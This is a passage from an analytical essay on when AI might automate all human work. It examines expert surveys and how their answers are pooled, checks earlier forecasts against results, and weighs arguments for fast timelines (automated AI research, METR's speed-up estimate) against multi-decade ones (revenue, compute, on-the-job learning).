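or 36%, well above her own 23%. The actual question was one step further removed because it asked for a share of people. Under the scoring rule that LEAP used, the best answer in titotal's example is the average share across all the possible futures, about 35%. Under a different common rule it would be about 20%.

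Hardly anyone would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question, with its descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, ran to three and a half pages. At least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. Some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress while others guessed at the vote, so the published average would mix the two.

The institute corrected the text, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid", but it defended the question. It argued that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but the institute can still score the forecasts by counting votes. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that the question separates a stubborn panelist's own opinion from what his colleagues are likely to conclude. titotal accepts the need for questions that can be scored, but would also ask for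 the panelist's own probability. That seems right, and it would add only one line to the form.

Yarrow Bouchard, whom titotal credits with finding the error, also objected that even the "slow" scenario included robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Panelists who expected less had no option that matched their view, and may have taken the slow scenario as a sign of what counts as normal.

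LEAP's question about AGI, which asks whether most of the panel will agree before 2100 that it exists, has some of the same problems, but here they probably push answers down rather than up because the event is likely. Suppose a panelist gives AGI an 85% chance by 2100. She expects the panel to recognise it nine times in ten if it exists, and to announce it wrongly one time in ten if it doesn't. Her answer should be 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1, or 78%. The median expert's 80% may therefore understate how likely the panel thinks AGI itself is, but the published answers don't provide enough information to calculate by how much.

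### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts first removes answers that make no sense as forecasts, such as a probability that falls as the years go by, and replaces "never" with a date 100 million years away.

It then fits a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. The fitted probability that the milestone arrives within t years is

F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx,

where Γ is a standard mathematical function that makes the total probability equal one. The analyst can adjust only two numbers. The shape k controls how slowly the curve gets going, and the scale θ stretches it along the time axis. Software tries different values of both until the curve passes as near as possible to the respondent's three points. "Near" here means the smallest sum of squared differences between the stated and the fitted probabilities.

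A respondent who gives the median HLMI answers in the fixed-probabilities format puts the chance at 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 years fits these answers well, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at the same dates.

Other people's answers fit much worse. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, for whom the fitted curve gives 99.98%. This person left one chance in ten that the wait would be longer than 150 years, and the curve leaves one in 5,000. Squared differences allow this because they treat a ten-point miss near certainty as no worse than a ten-point miss near even odds. He prefers the log loss,

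−Σ [p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)],

where p is the stated probability and q the fitted one. Its penalty grows without limit as the curve approaches a certainty that the respondent did not express. He also tried more flexible curves that pass exactly through all three points. Neither change moved the pooled result much. Most of the original fits were acceptable, although Adamczewski admits that he does not fully understand why the bad ones matter so little.

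The survey results depend heavily on how the individual answers are combined. AI Impacts takes each calendar year in turn and averages everyone's probability for that year. If it averaged the years that people name, the few who enter enormous numbers or "never" would outweigh everyone else. For a 50% chance of FAOL, the mean of the raw answers is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70.

For every milestone he checked, Adamczewski found that the median curve starts below the mean curve, climbs more steeply and ends above it. For example, suppose five people give chances of 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90% for full automation by 2060. The median is 5%, but the two high answers raise the mean to 32%. If the same five give 10%, 95%, 98%, 99% and 100% for 2300, the median is 98%, but the one low answer pulls the mean down to 80%.

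His results for the 2023 survey show how much the choices matter:

| What he pooled | Method | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI) | Mean, gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations (FAOL) | Mean, gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together | Median, flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110, against the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.)

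The year 2843 is a result of averaging, and hardly anyone in the survey thinks of the 2840s as a likely time for full automation. Adamczewski finds that even for the year 2500, most respondents' curves are close to 100%, while a sizeable minority's are far lower. Those lower curves rise very slowly, so the mean doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

The combined forecast in the bottom row gives tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL) equal weight. Adamczewski argues that the two questions are different framings of one question, and that readers who see them separately will pick the one they like. He looked at twenty articles citing the survey and found that six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither. Combining the two prevents that kind of selection. But if the list of jobs pushed the dates for occupations too late, or the lack of one left the dates for tasks too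 early, the combined figure mixes a better answer with a worse one.

He has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean, and chose it largely because it gives the same curve whether he pools probabilities or years. He also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme opinions. If two people answer 0.1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is about 5%, but this method gives about 1%. It fails on the survey data because a single answer of exactly 0% makes the pooled result zero.

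The median describes a respondent in the middle of the group. The mean is closer than the median to what an outsider should believe if she has no idea which respondents are right, because it counts the minority's doubts in proportion to how many people hold them. The median also leaves out much of the evidence relevant to a very long delay.

The median is also a poor summary when answers cluster at two extremes. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski finds one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%, so the median can jump from low to high when a few people near the boundary change their minds. The HLMI answers show no such split. Some of the FAOL split may come from the survey itself, since half the respondents used a format that produces much later dates. Some may also come from the fitted curves, which tend to run to 0% or 100% outside the years that people were thinking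 about.

Respondents disagree widely even in the combined forecast. The middle half of them put the chance at anywhere from 1% to 60% by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. The narrow band around the curve in the published ESPAI graphs shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion. Readers can easily mistake it for the range of opinions, but a larger sample would narrow the band even if respondents disagreed just as much. Researchers seem unaware of how far apart they are. When AI Impacts asked how much their views on the date of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot".

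### Who replies

In 2023, 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. Those who expect dramatic progress, or worry about it, may be the most likely to respond to such a survey.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds to this concern in the AI Impacts FAQ. Her replies are mostly about the questions on human extinction, but some also apply to the questions on dates. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and participants received $50. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit in protest after seeing the questions. The response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size. Grace cites an analysis suggesting a rate of about 10% when more than 20,000 people are invited, and a similar recent survey of AI researchers that got 4%.

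AI Impacts also looked up public information about samples of people who did and did not reply. Grace and colleagues report that people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with more than a thousand citations and people in Asia were also less likely than average to take part. Seniority makes little difference to the forecasts, but respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. A more representative sample would therefore give slightly earlier dates, whereas critics suspect it would give later ones.

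Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. This counts against the idea that the sample was mostly enthusiasts. It also means the headline dates come mostly from people who had not thought about the question in depth before taking a survey of about 16 minutes. By comparison, LEAP's panelists spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three waves and wrote explanations of their answers.

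Adding four publication venues in 2023 also made little difference. Forecasts by authors from the two original conferences and by authors from the new venues differed by about three months for HLMI and six years for FAOL. The FAOL date moved 48 years between the surveys, so the new venues can explain only a small part of that change.

People who answered the survey could still differ in opinion from those who didn't, in ways that age, region and citations don't reveal. When AI Impacts invited people who declined the 2024 survey to give a reason, only twelve did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent the effects of such research. Still, reply bias would have to be very large to match the 17-year difference due to question format or the 69-year difference between forecasts for tasks and for occupations.

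### Forecasts that have come due

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years, by 1985, machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Later surveys defined full automation in nearly the same way. The respondents to Michie's 1972 survey were more cautious as a group, though some expected human-level machines by 1992.

Forecasts stated as probabilities are harder to fault. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave their version of HLMI a 10% chance by 2022, and the 2016 ESPAI respondents gave theirs a 10% chance by 2025. Neither arrived by its date, but that should happen with nine in ten such forecasts. It takes dozens of 10% forecasts to judge whether a group's are sound, and Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

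The 2016 survey did ask about many smaller milestones, and its forecasts for these seemed very accurate at first. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that the experts' errors were small and that an outcome fell outside their 90% range only once, when AI failed to beat people at the video game Angry Birds in time. But Grace and colleagues found that later respondents gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016, even though some of the same milestones had meanwhile come closer or arrived. This suggests that the early accuracy was partly luck, since experts who understood the subject well would not have moved away from forecasts that were turning out right.

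The largest known miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd adds that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Formal validation could take several years, but if the solution holds, AI did in less than two years what researchers had expected to take about thirty. Even without that result, the forecast looks far too slow, because AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026.

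Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, had himself given only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. He has compared his own and other people's forecasts with the results so far:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
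| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most panelists: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most panelists: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On the mathematics and programming tests, Todd had expected more progress than the average panelist, so most of the panel was further off than he was. He judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and that experts did somewhat better. The superforecasters' record of accurate forecasts about world events evidently did not help them much here. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and by his estimate, what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

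Some forecasters have expected progress too soon. By September 2026, the website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions, and four had failed. Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Dario Amodei that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one correct prediction was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be bold, so its 20% success rate doesn't describe forecasters in general.

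More systematic optimists, such as the entrants in the AI Futures Project's open survey, have done better. Todd cites the project's estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in its *AI 2027* scenario, which most readers had considered extreme. The scenario underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company's at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was running at about $65 billion a year.

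### From benchmarks to jobs

The misses in Todd's table are closer to one surprise than to five independent ones. He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. The new trend held, and results in mathematics, programming and time horizons all exceeded his forecasts. If progress slows, the next set of forecasts could all be too high.

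Benchmarks also mostly cover work that is easy to score, such as computer-based problems with checkable answers. A forecaster can predict next year's FrontierMath result by extending the trend in past scores. But full automation depends on the tasks that are hardest to automate, many of them physical, such as rewiring an old house. A test score of 94% doesn't indicate when machines will be able to do those tasks.

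Forecasts of effects on jobs and the economy have tended to err the other way, by expecting change too soon. Radiologists are still at work five years after Hinton's date. Simon's forecast, which covered the whole range of human work, was also too early. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

Progress in mathematics gives some survey respondents good reason to bring their dates forward. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 which occupation would be among the last to become automatable, the largest group of answers (91) named computing and mathematical jobs. Another 77 named jobs in the sciences, and 56 named healthcare. Many respondents therefore reached a late date for full automation by thinking about the kind of work in which AI has since advanced fastest. Respondents who were thinking of surgeons or electricians have much less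 reason to bring their dates forward.

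## The case for full automation within about fifteen years

Forecasters who expect machines to be able to do all paid work by about 2041 usually argue that AI will soon be able to do the work of AI researchers, that it will then improve much faster than it does now, and that the resulting systems will be able to design whatever machines the remaining jobs require. Most of their published dates are for the first part of this sequence, which covers only cognitive work.

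### The latest forecasts

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones on the way to full automation. The first, the Automated Coder, is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead gave their dates for it in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). The table compares these dates with Alexander's forecast.

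| Forecaster | Milestone | Early date | Median | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | January 2027 (10%) | November 2027 | April 2030 (90%) |
| Brendan Halstead | Automated Coder | January 2027 (10%) | January 2029 | January 2050 (90%) |
| Eli Lifland | Automated Coder | June 2027 (10%) | January 2030 | October 2070 (90%) |
| Scott Alexander | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2027 (25%) | 2034 | 2045 (75%) |

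Neither milestone includes physical work. The three members of the project run the same model with their own settings and then adjust the result by judgment. Their medians differ by about two years and their 90% dates by forty. In the AI Futures Project's notes, Lifland writes that he moves his dates later mainly because the model may have undiscovered flaws. He likewise moved an earlier model's date for a similar milestone from December 2028 to a median of 2030, which he now thinks was closer. Halstead thought the model's probabilities were too confident, and cut them from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035.

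The AI Futures Project has quickly moved its forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and then to November 2027 in August. In November the project published an update on a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In that update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect the milestone in 2027, although in August even Kokotajlo had put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at only 50%. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

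These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The project was unclear about this until August. Some members were already assuming it, but the supplementary materials implied the opposite.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says he mostly defers to the project but prefers Lifland's later dates. He can't entirely follow the argument, on which Kokotajlo's dates partly depend, that a shortage of computing power won't slow the invention of better algorithms. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also doesn't fully accept the November forecast. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

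FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks forecasts from a wider group between 2023 and April 2026. The group includes the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, independent researchers, and the forecasting site Metaculus. The milestone is again cognitive work only, and FutureSearch admits that this definition fits some of the forecasts only loosely. Most of the group moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved their dates later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

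FutureSearch sees a problem in this pattern, because a forecaster who can predict the direction of her next revision should already have made it. The swings also suggest that these forecasters respond strongly to the latest few months of progress, and they read much of the same evidence, so their agreement in spring 2026 counts for less than fifteen independent opinions would.

One of the earliest company forecasts can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's March 2025 statement that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, which is again a standard for intellectual work.

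### From longer tasks to automated research

The argument begins with METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for this length at about 210 days over the longer run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In April 2026, METR measured a task length of about three hours at 80% reliability. If that length doubles every 135 days, AI will reach tasks that take a person a month of work (about 167 hours) in mid-2028, and a year of work (2,000 hours) in late 2029. At the longer-run rate of 210 days, the dates are the summer of 2029 and the summer of 2031.

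The faster rate also appears outside METR's tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted competing curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

What such an extrapolation implies for jobs is less clear. Lifland and colleagues concede that nobody knows what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. In August they therefore gave most weight to another measure, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so their simplest model assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate:

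u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d),

where u₀ is the uplift today, t is the time from now and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2 doublings. That is 21 months, so the coder arrives in May 2028.

The evidence for these inputs varies widely. A METR study published in February 2026 found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees, surveyed in April, reported an average uplift of 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the coder by about a year, to the spring of 2029, and starting from 4 brings it forward to the autumn of 2027. Doubling d to ten months delays it until early 2030. The estimate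 of d comes largely from the same staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Lifland and colleagues accept that the staff probably overestimate the benefit, but argue that a constant bias would not produce this growth.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first speeds up programmers, then handles parts of a research project under human direction, and finally runs the whole research cycle. The interviewees disagreed about how fast this would happen and what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

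The companies' own figures suggest they are somewhere in the second stage. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) collected these figures for the safety organisation Apollo Research in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. It also leads 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February 2026. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for each human workday.

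Each company chooses what to publish and how to measure it, and none of these numbers shows how much faster research goes. A workday of agent effort may produce much less than a human workday. People still set the overall direction and approve the major decisions. Pistillo and colleagues call decision-making the least advanced part of the handover.

The remaining human share matters because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes in which only some of the steps get faster. If AI makes a fraction p of the work instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the speed-up is

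1 / (1 − p).

Automating half of the work doubles the speed, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. Anthropic reports that around 80% of the time in Claude's sessions is spent waiting for a person to respond, so the sessions would finish in about a fifth of the time if people responded instantly. Companies therefore have a growing incentive to automate the last human steps. But automating 90% of the work could speed it up only modestly if the other 10% is slow, for example because experiments must wait for computing power.

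### Measuring the speed-up

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast in November because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing budgets, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. It was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the faster pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

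Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. (An increase of 0.8 doublings is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they keep only the model runs that match METR's estimate, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher becomes February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

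This argument relies heavily on one estimate. Lorica notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how it reached its conclusion.

It is also unclear what caused the speedup. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared and AI agents were too weak to have helped much. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025. Perhaps both companies got the same one-time boost from training models to reason, and Anthropic got it later. If so, progress would continue at the new rate rather than keep accelerating. METR's team partly agrees, since it thinks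 factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project find that a Superhuman AI Researcher still probably arrives by the end of 2027 if the recent rate of progress continues, with no further acceleration from automation. This estimate doesn't depend on what caused the recent rate, so nostalgebraist's explanation doesn't undermine it. But it assumes that the rate will last and that the group has correctly judged how far AI is from the milestone.

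OpenAI supplied a second kind of evidence in November 2026, when it published its models' pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same hidden sample of OpenAI's code. It fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Before that month the loss (on a logarithmic scale) fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, the loss improves as much in seven months as it did in the four years before the change.

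Loss falling seven times faster doesn't mean that AI research is going seven times faster. The forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem, so two years of accumulated research took effect almost at once. If so, the steep second line shows a company catching up, and it should flatten. That line also covers less than a year and only a few models.

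Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that it doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write working code. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and published the company's own loss curve alongside OpenAI's. General indexes of capability show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. In December, METR suggested that this mismatch might arise because models differ in how well they use additional output, but this is only a hypothesis, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. For now, the loss data are better evidence of a sudden improvement at OpenAI than of AI accelerating its own development.

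### Can AI choose what to research?

The speed-up METR estimated could come mostly from AI writing code and running experiments while people still supply the ideas. A Superhuman AI Researcher would also have to decide what is worth investigating, and do it well enough that a company no longer wanted its best people making those decisions.

People who expect full automation within about fifteen years can point to signs that AI's judgment about research is improving. Halstead's notes for the AI Futures Project cite preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research directions, on tasks with checkable answers. Pistillo and colleagues describe an Anthropic project in which AI agents designed every experiment and the only meaningful human role was to set the direction. Neither example shows that a model can come up with a valuable new method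 without being told where to look.

### From desk work to all work

Everything described so far could happen without robots that can do skilled physical work, such as rewiring a house. The case for full automation also depends on the claim that AI that surpasses human researchers will quickly design capable robots and the factories to make them cheaply. Feasibility in the ESPAI sense requires robots good enough for every physical job and production cheap enough to undercut wages, but it doesn't require a robot for every worker.

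People who hold this view offer much less evidence for this step than for the earlier ones. Lifland shortened his estimate of the time from the Automated Coder to stronger AI because he expects AI to automate hardware research, hardware production and the economy generally. Halstead thinks faster chip design and production would make the stage from coding to top-expert AI unlikely to last five years or more. Both treat physical automation as something that speeds up AI, but their dates are for cognitive milestones.

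The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also uses a rough method that covers the whole economy, extrapolating the leading AI companies' revenue, which was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1 times a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. This is close to the world economy's current output, so AI companies could hardly earn it unless AI did most kinds of work or made the economy far larger. The project gives the method some weight but notes that revenue trends change all the time. The trend is also weak evidence about robots, because it covers only the early growth of an industry that has not yet sold them.

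On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives probabilities for something close to this step. He considers AI that could advance technology by a century in a year if it controlled labs and factories. He gives a 25% chance that it will come within two years of AI that can do most knowledge work, 50% within ten years and 75% within fifty. He argues that the gap could be short because AI that reaches genius level should soon go far beyond it. But he notes that people usually need to use and tinker with one generation of technology before they can invent the next, which could slow any intelligence, however great. His answer is that technological progress has already sped up enormously since ancient times, so a much faster pace must be possible.

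AI of that kind could presumably build machines for any job, so his two forecasts together roughly indicate his view of full automation. If we draw straight lines between his stated points and treat the two waits as independent, the chance is about 30% by 2041. If a short first wait always came with a short second one, it would be about 45%. Robots might be able to do all physical work before AI reaches that level, so the true figure could be higher, but it can't exceed his chance of the knowledge-work milestone, which is about 66% by 2041. In his most likely scenario, AI automates more than half of jobs by the late 2030s and economic growth becomes extremely rapid around 2040. His numbers are still compatible with a less than even chance that machines will be able to do all work within fifteen years.

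### The chance of a late date or none

The people who expect the earliest dates differ greatly in the probability they give to late ones. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder will arrive after October 2070 or never, and Halstead gave the same chance for after January 2050 or never. Full automation includes programming, so each should give at least a 10% chance that it will come after the same date or never. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to anything after April 2030, again for coding alone. Alexander gives a 25% chance to dates after 2045, partly out of respect for the people who think AI will spread like an ordinary technology.

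None of these figures separates "never" from "very late". The project's model rules out "never" for coding, because its authors assume that AI will eventually be able to do all of today's coding tasks and more. They think it unrealistic that people would always remain better at some important ones. Any chance of "never" must come from the adjustments they make by hand, such as Lifland's allowance for unknown flaws.

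A forecast that assumes nobody slows AI down also understates the chance that full automation comes late or never, if it is read as a prediction of what will actually happen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt common limits on their models' capabilities until they can understand and monitor them better, and Kaplan says he is eager to collaborate on measures for this. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance of full automation by 2050 if development continues at full speed, but only 60% if there is a lasting slowdown, which she thinks is 20% likely. Her overall chance is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, so her chance of a later date or never rises from 10% to 16%.

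## The case for several decades

Most people who expect full automation to take several decades agree that AI is improving quickly, but they doubt that automated AI research can lead to the automation of all other human work within a few years. Progress also depends on computing power, experience of real workplaces and machines that can handle physical objects, and they expect all of these to advance more slowly than software.

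### Revenue and computing power

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median of about 20 years, or around 2045, for the full automation of remote work, and a 30% chance that it happens within ten years. The forecast doesn't cover physical work. Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, so he does think full automation is possible. His co-founder Tamay Besiroglu is one of the few people in FutureSearch's comparison whose forecast date moved later between 2023 and 2025.

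Erdil prefers to forecast by extrapolating revenue, especially that of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on. No benchmark measures how much of the world's remote work AI can do, and labor's share of US income is changing so slowly that extrapolating it would give a date a century or more away. He estimates that people who could do their jobs from home earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide, so AI that did all this work should bring in roughly that much.

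If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualized revenue had risen steadily by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take centuries. Erdil expects something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He cites internet companies as a precedent. Their combined revenue doubled about once a year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000.

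He adds that any slowdown would put the date decades away, which is too strong. Suppose revenue starts at the $100 billion that customers spent on Nvidia's chips in 2024, and the first doubling takes a year. Reaching $20 trillion requires 7.6 doublings. That takes about 33 years if the growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling, 18 years if it falls by 20%, and 11 years if it falls by 10%.

AI companies' revenue growth has not slowed so far. In April 2025, Erdil estimated the whole industry's annual revenue at low tens of billions of dollars. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year. This favors the earlier dates, though the internet boom also lasted a decade before it slowed.

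Erdil's second calculation compares the computing power of chips and human brains. He expects AI to need, at first, at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. He estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 8 × 10²⁴ for the world's population. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-center chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹, roughly one two-thousandth as many. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, in 20 years they will have about ten times the computing power of all human brains. Erdil treats the comparison with brains as a default guess, because it is unclear whether AI will use computing power more or less efficiently than the brain.

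People who expect earlier dates reply that AI will soon speed up its own development. Erdil gives only about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithms improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while computing power no more than doubles. He argues that a researcher's job is as messy as other remote jobs, that testing ideas takes computing power and data, and that many important ideas work only at a large scale. He admits that these arguments "are not very strong". METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, which is some evidence against him but far from the tenfold acceleration he thinks unlikely.

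Critics also object that Erdil leaves out how much faster and smarter than people AI could become. They argue that technology would surely advance more slowly if the cleverest person alive were only as able as today's average person and everyone thought 50 times more slowly, so machines that far above us ought to speed it up. Erdil does expect explosive growth, but only after AI has spread through much of the economy and helped produce more chips and data.

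### Learning on the job

An AI model can do well on a test and still make a poor employee. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in a June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast that this is because models don't improve with practice as people do. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated their work five out of ten, and it didn't improve, while his human editors kept getting better by noticing what he and his audience liked.

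A model can pick up Patel's preferences during a session but loses them when the session ends, and written instructions are a poor substitute. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and leaving notes for the next one. He thought that if AI progress had stopped when he was writing, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared.

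Training also gets slower as tasks get longer, because an AI may have to work for hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. Companies also have far less recorded computer use to train on than internet text. Even ideas that look simple in hindsight take time to get right. Patel notes that two years passed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o1, its first model trained to reason through problems step by step.

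Patel still expects these difficulties to be solved fairly soon. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. His median is therefore closer to Alexander's than to Erdil's, and he considers a wait of several decades less likely but possible. AI companies have been increasing the computing power they use for training more than fourfold a year, which multiplies it a thousandfold in five years. Patel thinks limits on chips, electricity and money will end this growth by about 2030, and that progress will then have to come mostly from better algorithms. If AGI has not arrived by then, he thinks life could stay fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

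In the comments, a co-author of *AI 2027* put even odds on human-like learning by the end of 2028, because he expected automated research to make such inventions come sooner. Ryan Greenblatt disputed that the obstacle is fundamental. He argued that people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could work in much the same way. AI needs more examples than people do and is worse at judging its own work, but it is improving in both respects.

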